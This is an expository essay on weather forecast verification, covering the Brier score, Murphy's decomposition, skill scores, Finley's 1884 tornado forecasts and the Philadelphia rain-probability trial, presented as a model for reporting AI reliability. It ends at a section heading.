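# Weather forecast verification as a model for reporting the reliability of AI systems

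## How a forecast is checked and scored

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what happened, by rules fixed in advance. Weather services do this routinely and publish the results, including the failures. Meteorologists have never fully agreed on how to do it, and *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a note from the US weather service, dates the arguments back to the first routine forecasts. Those arguments produced a small set of methods that need only a forecast and a record of the outcome. Because the methods are not specific to weather, they might also be used to report how reliable AI systems are. People now rely on these systems but have few ways to check how often they go wrong.

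### From the forecast to the published score

A service that forecasts rain for one town first defines the event by place, period and amount, such as more than 0.2 millimetres (the threshold in World Meteorological Organization guidelines) in the airport gauge from one midnight to the next. "Rain tomorrow" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether a few drops count. The service then issues a forecast marked with the date and time, before anyone knows the outcome, and keeps it unaltered. The gauge reading a day later is the observation. Once the service has enough pairs of forecasts and observations, it scores them with a formula it chose beforehand and publishes the scores.

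The rules are usually in writing. The US National Weather Service's *Verification Procedures* (2009) is a numbered and dated instruction that opens with a list of changes since the November 2005 edition it replaced. The US government's Space Weather Prediction Center, which forecasts geomagnetic storms, posts its verification statistics beside a glossary with the formulas. It does so because, according to its *Forecast Verification* page, people cannot use the forecasts effectively without knowing what the forecasts can and cannot do.

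*Forecast verification*, by the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), is a standard guide to the methods. The group compares a forecast to an experiment, which isn't complete until someone looks at the result. It lists three main reasons to verify forecasts: to track whether they are improving, to find out what is going wrong, and to compare forecasting systems.

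Observations are the weak point of verification more often than an outsider might expect. Rain gauges have errors, and a gauge at the airport may miss a shower over the harbour. JWGFVR concedes that verifiers usually ignore such errors, "rightly or wrongly", which does little harm as long as observation errors are much smaller than forecast errors.

### Two meanings of "reliability"

In ordinary speech and in engineering, a reliable system is one that works dependably. Meteorologists use the word more narrowly. They call a forecaster reliable if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that rain falls on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance. A system can be reliable in either sense without being reliable in the other. For example, a forecasting program that never crashes may give a 90% chance to events that happen half the time.

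Here, "calibration" means the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and "reliability" means how dependably a system works in use. The one exception is the term "reliability diagram", which refers to a plot of calibration but is too well established to change.

### The Brier score

A yes-or-no forecast is easy to score because the verifier can count hits and misses in a two-by-two table. A probability forecast is harder to score. If the service gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast was not exactly wrong, because it also implied a 20% chance of a dry day. A single outcome is very little evidence of how good a probability forecast was, so verifiers score these forecasts in sets.

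The usual formula comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page article by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, where rain probabilities were still an experiment. In its modern form, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t-y_t)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_t$ is the probability stated on occasion $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever the weather does. (Brier added up the squared differences for "rain" and for "no rain" separately. His scale therefore runs from 0 to 2, and his figures are double the modern ones.)

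An invented record will serve for everything that follows. Over 200 days a service states only two probabilities:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 80% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

On a day forecast at 20%, the squared difference is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it does not. The 10 wet days contribute 6.4 and the 90 dry ones 3.6. On the days forecast at 80%, the 70 wet ones contribute 2.8 and the 30 dry ones 19.2. The total is 32, and dividing by the 200 days gives a Brier score of 0.16. The 30 dry days forecast at 80% account for 60% of the total.

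A score of 0.16 can't be judged good or bad on its own, because it depends on how hard the weather was to forecast and combines two faults that need different remedies.

### The reliability diagram

A verifier can tell the faults apart by plotting the forecasts against what happened. The verifier groups the forecasts by stated probability, using bins if there are many different values, and calculates how often the event occurred in each group. Stated probability goes on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. The number of forecasts behind each point is shown beside it or in a small bar chart.

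The invented record gives two points, one at a height of 10% for the 20% forecasts and one at 70% for the 80% forecasts. Both lie ten percentage points below the diagonal, so the service overforecasts, meaning that it states too high a chance of rain, in both cases. A horizontal line at 40% marks the base rate, because rain fell on 80 of the 200 days. One point is far below that line and the other far above it, so the service does distinguish wetter days from drier ones, even though its percentages are too high. If the two points were at the same height, the service's choice between 20% and 80% would carry no information about rain.

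The number of forecasts in each bin matters as much as the points. If the true chance of rain on the first hundred days had been 20%, and each day's rain were independent of the next, the number of wet days would typically differ from 20 by about 4. Ten wet days is 10 too few, a gap two and a half times as large, which luck would seldom produce. With only ten forecasts in the bin, one wet day where the service expected two could easily be luck. Brier wanted the counts for another reason. He tabulated 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and found that the forecaster's scale needed adjusting, then warned that even a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not establish that forecasts are useful. To judge usefulness, a reader also has to know how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, because those forecasts are the most useful.

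Pooling unlike cases can make a poor record look good. Suppose a different service forecasts a 20% chance of rain on 100 summer days and 100 winter days, and rain falls on 10 of the summer days and 30 of the winter days. The pooled record shows rain on 40 of 200 days, which puts it exactly on the diagonal, even though the forecasts were too high in summer and too low in winter. For this reason, JWGFVR recommends splitting a record by season, region or intensity, provided that each part keeps enough cases for a meaningful result.

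### Murphy's split of the score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy turned the picture into arithmetic. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) he broke the Brier score into three terms:

$$BS=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-P_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

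$P_k$ is one of the probabilities the forecaster used, $n_k$ is the number of times the forecaster used it, $\bar y_k$ is the fraction of those times that the event happened, and $\bar y$ is the base rate.

The calibration term is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts at each point. A value of zero means perfect calibration. Meteorologists call this term "reliability", which is confusing because a larger value means a less reliable forecast. In the example both distances are 0.1, so the term is 0.01.

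Resolution is the average squared distance from the points to the horizontal base-rate line. It measures how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it is not. It is subtracted in the formula, so higher resolution lowers the score. Both distances are 0.3, so the resolution is 0.09.

Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, so the forecaster can't change it. With a base rate of 0.4, it is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Its maximum is 0.25, in a place where it rains on exactly half the days, and it is zero where it rains every day or never.

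Put together, 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16, the same score as before.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter explanation of the sum by comparing the real forecasts with two imaginary sets. The first replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed after it, so 20% becomes 10% and 80% becomes 70%. This corrected set scores 0.15. The second set states the base rate every day and scores 0.24. The calibration term is how much the correction would lower the real forecasts' score, 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01. Resolution is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than the base-rate forecasts, 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09.

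The table shows how the terms differ across four ways of forecasting the same 200 days. The last column, skill, compares each score with 0.24, the score for forecasting the base rate every day.

| Forecasts | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80%, as issued | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 33% |
| Corrected to 10% and 70% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| 40% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0% |
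| 20% and 80% swapped | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.52 | −117% |

The forecaster who says 40% every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 40% of the days. The reliability diagram has a single point, which lies on the diagonal. But nobody can use the forecast to decide anything about a particular day, because it never changes. The service with the slightly inflated percentages is less well calibrated but far more useful. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is useful, since anyone who knows the base rate can achieve it.

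Swapping the labels shows how separate calibration and resolution are. The swapped forecasts are dreadful, but their resolution is unchanged because they still sort the days into the same two groups. A user who noticed the mistake could repair them by reading 80% as 10% and 20% as 70%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a forecaster can in principle always correct calibration afterwards by statistical means, but that no such correction improves resolution. Better resolution requires better information about the weather. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) extends both properties to forecasts of every kind, from single numbers to whole probability distributions, and describes calibration as an absence of systematic mistakes and resolution as high information content.

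Many forecasters use dozens of different probabilities, so the verifier has to group them into bins. Siegert points out that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the score of the forecasts as issued, because the calculation replaces each forecast with the average of its bin. If the bins are so narrow that almost every one holds a single forecast, the observed frequency in those bins can only be 0% or 100%, and the calibration term measures mostly noise.

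### Skill, and the choice of something to beat

The skill score answers the objection that 0.16 means nothing by itself. It sets the forecast against a reference forecast, a simple one that a useful forecast must beat, such as the long-term average or "tomorrow will be like today". The general formula works for almost any score:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{S_r-S_f}{S_r-S_p}$$

Here $S_f$ is the forecast's score, $S_r$ the reference forecast's score and $S_p$ the score of a perfect forecast. Where a perfect score is zero, as with the Brier score, the formula reduces to one minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the reference forecast's. For the invented service it is 1 − 0.16/0.24, or 33%, so the forecast's error is a third smaller than that of someone who knew only the base rate. Zero means no improvement on the reference, and a negative figure means users would have done better with the reference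 forecast. The same formula applies to distances. If forecasts of a storm's position miss by 60 kilometres on average and the reference forecast misses by 100, the skill is 40%.

Brier's article already contains the comparison, though not under this name. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. But nobody could have known that rate in advance. Brier calculated that if past records had suggested 20%, forecasting 20% every time would have scored 0.44. A forecaster who sensed that the period would be wetter than usual deserves credit for it, so the reference forecast should be one that somebody could have issued at the time.

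The reference forecast should also be a decent one, because a service can make its skill look higher by choosing a weak one. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009 with a relative of the Brier score that applies to whole distributions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.138 degrees, compared with 0.215 for the long-term average, which makes the skill about 36%. But Europe was warming over those years, and a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature had an error of only 0.179. Measured against that reference, the same forecasts have a skill of about 23%, so about a third of their apparent skill came from using a weak reference.

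Forecasts of rare events need to be compared with a reference forecast. If something happens on 1% of occasions, a person who says "1%" every time gets a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks much better than the rain forecaster's 0.16 but takes no skill. Rare events also need long records. Two hundred forecasts of a 1% event will include about two cases of it, so the next case can change the skill score a lot.

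### Why the forecaster should not shade the number

People who know how they will be scored tend to aim for a good score. Brier complained of forecasters "hedging" and "playing the system", and observed that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. He wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they actually believed. Statisticians now call such a score a proper scoring rule.

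Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70% and considers announcing 90% to sound more decisive. If it rains, the bolder number pays: the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.01, a gain of 0.08. If it stays dry, the squared error rises from 0.49 to 0.81, a loss of 0.32. By the forecaster's own lights rain comes seven times in ten, so the average result is 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32, a net loss of 0.04. Announcing 50% to be on the safe side costs the same 0.04. In general, a forecaster who believes $b$ and states $s$ expects a score of

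$$b(1-b)+(s-b)^2$$

and the only way to get rid of the second part is to state $s=b$. Small departures cost little and large ones a great deal. Announcing certainty of rain on a 70% belief costs 0.09 on average. A forecaster who tries to beat the system with nothing but zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, is in Brier's words "fooling nobody but himself".

Some scores that look sensible don't give honest forecasts the best expected score. Suppose the service used the unsquared difference between probability and outcome. A forecaster who believed the probability was 70% would have an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 by announcing 70%, but only 0.30 by announcing 100%, so the score would reward exaggeration. Counting the share of days on which the outcome the forecaster rated more likely occurred has a related defect, because it gives the same credit to a forecast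 of 51% as to one of 99%.

*Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) shows that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone is trying to influence the forecaster. Propriety therefore matters even for a computer program, which has no career to protect. Under an improper score, a system that states the true probabilities can score worse than one that distorts them, and a buyer comparing the two would pick the wrong one. JWGFVR notes that the skill score is not strictly proper, even when the underlying Brier score is. The skill score is therefore better suited to published summaries than to deciding bonuses.

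### Consistency, quality and value

A forecast with a good score may not be good in every sense of the word. In a 1993 essay, Murphy attributed many disagreements between forecasters and users to their different meanings of "good", and he distinguished three. Consistency is the agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is the agreement between the forecast and the observations. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions.

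A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% but announces 90% lacks consistency, even if it rains. Outsiders can rarely detect this because they don't know what the forecaster believed. A proper scoring rule is the nearest thing to a remedy, because it makes consistency the forecaster's best policy. A forecaster who is 70% sure of rain and says only "rain" is also inconsistent, and leaves out most of what a user would want to know. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy calling this omission of uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", one that generally also does the greatest possible damage to quality and value.

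The scores in this section all measure a forecast's quality, but a high-quality forecast can have little value to users, and a low-quality one can have a lot. JWGFVR gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and helps nobody. Its opposite example is a computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but puts each storm in the wrong spot. That forecast would do badly on most standard scores, but a human forecaster preparing a public warning might find it very useful. At an airport, where unexpected fog is expensive, deliberately overforecasting fog may help users even though it gets a poor Brier score.

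A forecast's value depends on its user as well as on the forecast itself. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, take as their motto Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it by influencing what people decide. A well-calibrated probability helps many different users, since each can weigh the cost of protection against the loss it would prevent. But according to Murphy, the relation between quality and value is not linear, and a single measure of quality may even improve while value falls. So a weather service can publish its quality scores for everyone, but it has to study its users to learn what the forecasts are worth to them.

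To report on a deployed AI system in this way, a developer would have to define a failure beforehand, predict how often failures will occur, and record what the system does for real users. The developer would then have to score the prediction against that record, compare the score with that of a simple reference forecast, and publish the result even when it is embarrassing.

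## Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884

The first weather services began scoring their forecasts within about a year of starting to issue them, and the obvious score was the percentage that came true. In 1884, Army Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts exposed the main weakness of that score. Forecasters still use several of the measures his critics proposed.

### Early scores in Britain and the United States

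Robert FitzRoy, a naval officer who headed the Meteorological Department of Britain's Board of Trade, issued his first storm warnings to shipping in February 1861. In July the Board's Wreck Department began checking the warnings against reports from coastal observers, mostly coastguards. FitzRoy resented these checks. *The History of the British Meteorological Office to 1905* (Burton, 1989) describes his own checks as a loose collection of station records, newspaper extracts and statements from ports.

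After FitzRoy's suicide in 1865, a committee under the scientist Francis Galton reviewed his department and preferred the Wreck Department's figures. The Wreck Department scored each warning separately at every station, which heavily affected the results. The north-east coast of England had nine observing stations, so if FitzRoy warned the whole coast and a gale reached only one station, it counted one correct warning and eight wrong ones, or 11% correct. If the coast had counted as a single sea area, the same warning would have been 100% correct. Burton rescored the warnings of December 1863 both ways and found 236 of 387 correct (61%) by station and 68 of 76 (90%) by sea area. For a sample of three days in 1863, the figures were 44% and 76%.

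Neither rule is clearly right. A port that stayed calm had a false alarm, whatever happened further along the coast. But the observers stood on land, where the wind is usually weaker than at sea. Each warning also lasted 72 hours, long enough for FitzRoy to get credit for some gales he had not foreseen. FitzRoy had objected to the station count while he was alive, and the committee dismissed his objections.

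The committee wanted to keep the storm warnings and drop the daily forecasts. The last public forecast appeared in May 1866, and in December the Board suspended the warnings as well. A furore brought the warnings back within a year, according to an extract from Malcolm Walker's history of the Met Office in the Royal Meteorological Society's *History Group Newsletter* (2015). Public forecasts did not resume until 1879.

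The U.S. weather service was part of the army until 1890, and it published its own success rates. The U.S. Army Signal Service's *History of the Signal Service with Catalogue of Publications, Instruments and Stations* (1884) reports that 76.8% of the service's forecasts from November 1871 to October 1872 came true, as did about 70% of the 354 storm signals it issued in the year to June 1872. For the following year, the service gave figures by region, from 74% in the Northwest to 81.5% in New England. It gave no reference forecast for comparison, so readers could not tell whether New England had better forecasts or weather that was easier to predict.

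### Finley's experiment

John P. Finley was a sergeant in the same service. From March to May 1884 he forecast tornadoes for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he marked each district as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. When scoring the forecasts, he treated "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and counted it as correct if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during the period. More than 800 stations reported, a number Finley considered too small for so large a territory.

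His paper gave the results by month and district. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled them in a two-by-two table:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's measure was the percentage correct. The hits and correct negatives make 2,708 of 2,803, or 96.6%. He printed the percentages without comment.

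Finley's forecasts look much less impressive on two other ratios from the table, which US forecasters now use for tornado warnings. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian research centre, gives a probability of detection of just over half (28 of the 51 tornado occasions) and a false alarm ratio of 72%. The false alarm ratio varied widely over the three months. It was 86% in March and 56% in April. In May it was 20% for the eight-hour forecasts and 86% for a set of 16-hour ones, though the 20% is based on only ten tornado forecasts.

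### Gilbert's reply

The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert published a friendly reply in the same journal two months later. In the opening (reprinted in Halbert 2021, *Library Series*), he praised Finley's progress and objected only to the scoring. Finley had given a correct "no tornado" the same credit as a correct "tornado", although the first is far easier. Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without looking at a weather map, would have been right on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%.

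Finley's tornado forecasts had therefore lowered his score. He was right in 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts and wrong in the other 72, so he would have had 44 more correct answers if he had never forecast a tornado. The same problem can affect any headline percentage about a rare event, including the accuracy figures that developers publish for AI models.

Gilbert proposed two replacements. The first leaves out the correct negatives and divides the hits by all the occasions with a tornado, a tornado forecast or both:

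$$\frac{28}{28+72+23}=\frac{28}{123}=0.228$$

Gilbert was dissatisfied with this ratio because it tends to be high for common events and low for rare ones. The same forecasts score 2,680/2,775, or 0.966, when "no tornado" counts as the event.

The second ratio removes the hits that luck would produce. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, a base rate of 1.8%. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random would therefore expect 100 × 51/2,803 hits, or 1.82. Gilbert subtracted these from both the top and the bottom:

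$$\frac{28-1.82}{123-1.82}=0.216$$

Random forecasts score 0 on average and perfect forecasts score 1. The score is the same whether tornadoes or their absence count as the event, which fixes the defect in the first ratio. The correction for chance is small here because so few random tornado forecasts would succeed.

### Peirce's and Doolittle's measures

The philosopher C. S. Peirce published a different answer in *Science* that November. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster made a fraction $i$ of the forecasts and that a guesser made the rest. Suppose the guesser says "tornado" with probability $g$, whatever the weather. The infallible forecaster catches every tornado in its share and raises no false alarms, so

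$$i+(1-i)g=\frac{28}{51}=0.549 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-i)g=\frac{72}{2752}=0.026$$

The left-hand equation gives the share of tornado occasions that had a tornado forecast, and the right-hand one gives the share of tornado-free occasions that had a false alarm. Subtracting the second from the first gives $i=0.523$. Finley's record is what we would expect from a forecaster who knew the answer 52% of the time and otherwise guessed "tornado" about once in 18 tries.

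M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, presented a third approach in Washington in December 1884 and published it the next year. It starts from two shares that a forecaster would like to be high: the share of tornado forecasts that came true, 28/100, and the share of tornado occasions with a correct forecast, 28/51. Doolittle took the 1.82 lucky hits out of every term and multiplied:

$$\frac{28-1.82}{100-1.82}\times\frac{28-1.82}{51-1.82}=0.267\times0.532=0.142$$

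In terms of the Brier score, this number is the resolution of Finley's forecasts divided by the uncertainty. If a reader had taken "tornado" to mean a 28% chance and "no tornado" to mean a 0.9% chance, which is how often tornadoes occurred after each forecast in Finley's record, the forecasts would have had a skill score of 14%. If the reader had taken them to mean 100% and 0%, the skill score would have been about −90%. Finley could evidently pick out the more dangerous occasions, but a tornado was still unlikely on most of them.

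Like resolution, Doolittle's measure stays the same if the forecast labels are swapped, so a forecaster who was wrong every time would score a perfect 1.

In 1888 Doolittle also corrected Finley's own percentage for chance. Random forecasts with the same totals would produce 1.82 hits and 2,653.82 correct negatives, or about 2,655.6 correct answers. Finley had 2,708:

$$\frac{2708-2655.6}{2803-2655.6}=0.355$$

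Doolittle offered this as a demonstration and claimed no scientific value for it. The original percentage mixed easy forecasts with hard ones, and Doolittle thought that correcting such percentages for chance only "renders their worthlessness less apparent".

### Why the marks differ

| Measure | Finley | Always "no tornado" | Later name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 0.966 | 0.982 | same |
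| Gilbert's first ratio | 0.228 | 0 | threat score, critical success index |
| Gilbert's second ratio | 0.216 | 0 | Gilbert skill score, equitable threat score |
| Peirce (1884) | 0.523 | 0 | true skill statistic |
| Doolittle (1885) | 0.142 | undefined | squared correlation |
| Doolittle (1888) | 0.355 | 0 | Heidke skill score |

Much of the disagreement is about how heavily to count a false alarm. Peirce's measure divides the 72 false alarms by the 2,752 tornado-free occasions, so they barely lower the score. They lower Gilbert's ratios much more, because the denominator adds them to only 51 tornado occasions. With 144 false alarms and everything else unchanged, Peirce's measure would have fallen from 0.523 to 0.497, and Gilbert's second ratio from 0.216 to 0.130.

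The measures also differ in how likely a tornado must be before forecasting one improves the expected score. The threshold is 50% for the percentage correct, about 19% for Gilbert's first ratio with Finley's totals, and 1.8%, the base rate, for Peirce's measure. Tornadoes followed only 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts, so he would have had a higher percentage correct if he had issued none. A forecaster who wanted a high score would therefore issue no tornado forecasts under the percentage correct but issue them freely under Peirce's measure. Murphy found no sign that anybody in the 1880s discussed this effect on forecasters.

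The right threshold depends on what people do with the forecast. In an 1890 paper on the value of forecasts, Nichols argued that a chance too small to justify an ordinary weather forecast might justify a tornado warning, because more is at stake. None of the measures in the table includes the cost of a false alarm or the harm from a missed tornado, although Peirce's paper gave a separate formula for the average profit per forecast.

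### Near misses

All these formulas use the four counts, which depend on how a hit is defined. After Finley had asked several people to join the discussion, Hazen objected in *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887) that Gilbert's method ignored distance. A tornado just outside the district named in the forecast counted twice against the forecaster, as a false alarm in that district and a miss in the neighboring one.

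Finley's forecasts for June 1885 had 8 hits, 32 false alarms and 13 misses, which is 15% by Gilbert's first ratio. Hazen raised the score to 49% by giving full credit for tornadoes near the middle of the district and partial credit for those nearer its edge or in a neighbouring district. The complaint was fair, much like FitzRoy's about the coastal stations. But Hazen chose the weights after the month was over and did not test them on another month, so the 49% is weak evidence of Finley's ability.

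Another writer, Curtis, scored the same month with the same ratio and got 21%, so the two must have counted some forecasts or storms differently. Curtis thought the fixed districts were the mistake, and proposed that the forecaster instead place a card representing an area of perhaps 400 by 600 miles on the day's weather map, wherever tornadoes seemed likely. A verifier could then compare the number of tornadoes inside and outside that area. Murphy notes that official US forecasts adopted a rectangle of the same proportions in the early 1950s.

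### New methods

By 1889 the argument had moved from tornadoes to forecasts in general. H. H. Clayton, who used forecasts from the Blue Hill Observatory in Massachusetts as the test case, listed four things that a verification method should do:

1. Find the point at which forecasts cease to have value.
2. Determine how much of their success is due to chance.
3. Measure success by how far the forecasts depart from chance and approach the observations.
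4. Arrange the results so that the weak points show and forecasters can see how to improve.

Clayton reasoned that people already know their local climate, so a forecast is useful only if it improves on that knowledge, which serves as the reference forecast. He also objected that Gilbert's correction for chance used the frequency of the event during the forecast period instead of its frequency in an earlier record. Brier raised this point again in 1950.

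Clayton's own table shows that the problem extended beyond rare events. Of 154 forecasts in early 1889, 128 (83%) correctly predicted whether measurable rain or snow would fall. Always forecasting dry weather would have been right 79% of the time. Gilbert's second ratio for the same forecasts was 0.35. A Signal Service percentage in the high seventies might therefore have reflected considerable skill or almost none.

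The German meteorologist Köppen doubted that forecasts could be judged by any single number and preferred to compare what followed each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.9% of the others. Neither Finley's 96.6% nor Gilbert's 98.2% shows this difference. The German marine observatory had been tabulating its forecasts against observations in a similar way since 1886. For the public, Köppen recommended a direct statement with concrete examples and as few excuses as possible.

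### Official practice

American practice changed much less. In 1891 Clayton was still urging the Weather Service to verify its forecasts fully by a method like his. He complained that the methods in use could not show how close forecasts came to perfection, or support fair comparisons between places or periods. Murphy concludes that the new measures had little direct influence for a century, during which other people reinvented several of them. Heidke published Doolittle's 1888 measure in 1926, and Gilbert's first ratio reappeared under new names in 1949 and 1975.

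Officials ended Finley's public forecasts because of how they expected people to react, a question the disputed scores could not have settled. The National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* reports that General William B. Hazen, head of the Signal Corps, ordered an end to tornado forecasting in 1887. Corfidi (1999), in *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center*, describes a ban on the word "tornado" in forecasts, which kept Finley's predictions from the public after 1886. Both quote the same reason, that the harm or fear from a prediction "would eventually be greater than that which results from the tornado itself".

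The civilian Weather Bureau kept the ban when it took over. Its officials still feared panic and also thought they knew too little about the upper atmosphere to forecast tornadoes for small areas. Corfidi cites an Oklahoma official who believed that damp storm shelters had killed more people than tornadoes ever had. The ban lasted until 1938. On 17 March 1952 the Bureau's new severe weather unit issued its first public tornado forecast, for an area from eastern Texas to Louisiana. Two tornadoes occurred, both outside the area.

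## Rain probabilities from the US Weather Bureau and from television

Finley could call a district only favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, and much of the dispute over his record came from that restriction. If a forecaster states probabilities instead, anyone can check the forecasts by counting how often the event followed each stated probability. The US Weather Bureau began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, after decades of local trials, and its forecasters were well calibrated. Researchers later checked The Weather Channel, which publishes the same kind of forecast commercially. When it gave a low probability of rain, rain fell far less often than forecast.

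### Early probability forecasts

Meteorologists long credited W. E. Cooke, who wrote about forecasts in Western Australia in 1906, with the first explicit treatment of a forecast's uncertainty. Murphy (1998), in *The Early History of Probability Forecasts*, reports that others had discussed parts of the idea before Cooke. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, the first recognisably modern probability forecasts may have been Hallenbeck's in 1920, which gave a numerical probability for a clearly defined event. The Weather Bureau office in Roswell, New Mexico, issued them for the Pecos Valley.

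The idea spread slowly. In a 1944 report that the blogger Lyons quotes, Brier told the Bureau that probability statements would make forecasts more valuable and easier to verify. Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting* describes several local trials. In the winter of 1949–50, forecasters in Salt Lake City attached a confidence factor to each forecast, with good results. After four winters of forecasts in San Francisco, an analyst named Root concluded that experienced forecasters could give economically useful rain probabilities up to two days ahead. The Travelers Weather Service, a private company, began making experimental rain probability forecasts in the mid-1950s, according to Wilks.

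Frederick Sanders studied probability forecasts in the weather laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He found that forecasters had skill in assigning probabilities to many kinds of weather event up to three days ahead. In 1958 he also split the score into two parts, fifteen years before Murphy's three-part version. In the notation used earlier, the split is

$$BS=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-P_k)^2+\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$$

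The first part is the calibration term. The second part measures how much outcomes vary after each stated probability, and it equals Murphy's uncertainty minus his resolution. It is zero only if each stated probability was always followed by rain or always followed by dry weather. For the invented service that said 20% or 80%, the two parts are 0.01 and 0.15.

### The Philadelphia trial

The Weather Bureau's Philadelphia office ran a trial from February 1963 to January 1965. Four times a day, the forecaster on duty gave a chance of rain for each 12-hour period ahead, usually in steps of ten percentage points. The office counted a period as wet if the gauge at the international airport collected a measurable amount. Its reference forecast was 22.5%, the average frequency of wet periods over the previous 20 years.

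Stallard tabulated the results for the period from 12 to 24 hours after the weather map that the forecaster was using:

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | With rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| 80% | 35 | 28 | 80% |
| 70% | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 37 | 61% |
| 50% | 23 | 12 | 52% |
| 40% | 49 | 18 | 37% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 22 | 33% |
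| 20% | 157 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 20.5 | 10% |
| Under 10% (average 2%) | 781 | 22 | 3% |

(The half forecasts come from dividing the 15% and 25% forecasts equally between the neighbouring rows.)

For stated probabilities from 10% to 80%, the observed frequency is within about three points of the stated one. Some of that agreement is luck, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically be about 10 points off on 23 forecasts at 50%, and about 6 points off on 61 forecasts at 60%. The table is good evidence that the forecasters were well calibrated, but a repeat of the trial would probably not have matched so closely.

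The forecasts for later periods were less skillful. From 24 to 36 hours ahead, rain followed 35 of the 70 forecasts at 60%. From 36 to 48 hours ahead, it followed 5 of the 16 forecasts at 50%. The skill score, calculated from the counts in Stallard's tables, falls from about 40% for the first period to 24% for the second and 11% for the third. (Stallard's summary gives 41%, 33% and 5%, which do not all agree with the counts.) Most of the fall came from lower resolution, as the forecasters used high probabilities less often and had more trouble telling wet periods from dry ones. Stallard concluded that beyond 36 hours the average forecaster could not distinguish probabilities ten points apart in the upper part of the scale, and recommended steps of 20 points there.

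For five months the office checked its forecasts against ten stations between Baltimore and Newark as well as against the airport gauge. A forecast of 30% can never exactly match the outcome at one gauge, which is always 0% or 100%, but it can match the share of ten stations that record rain. For forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead, using the ten stations instead of the single gauge raised the skill score from 40% to 55%.

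But the ten-station check also changed the definition of rain. It counted 0.05 inches, or any rain that lasted more than an hour, while the airport check required 0.01 inches. The trial therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra gauges. The stated probabilities averaged 17%, but rain occurred 14% of the time by the airport rule and 22% by the ten-station rule, so the same forecasts were too high by the first rule and too low by the second. The same problem had arisen with FitzRoy's storm warnings a century earlier.

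### The national programme

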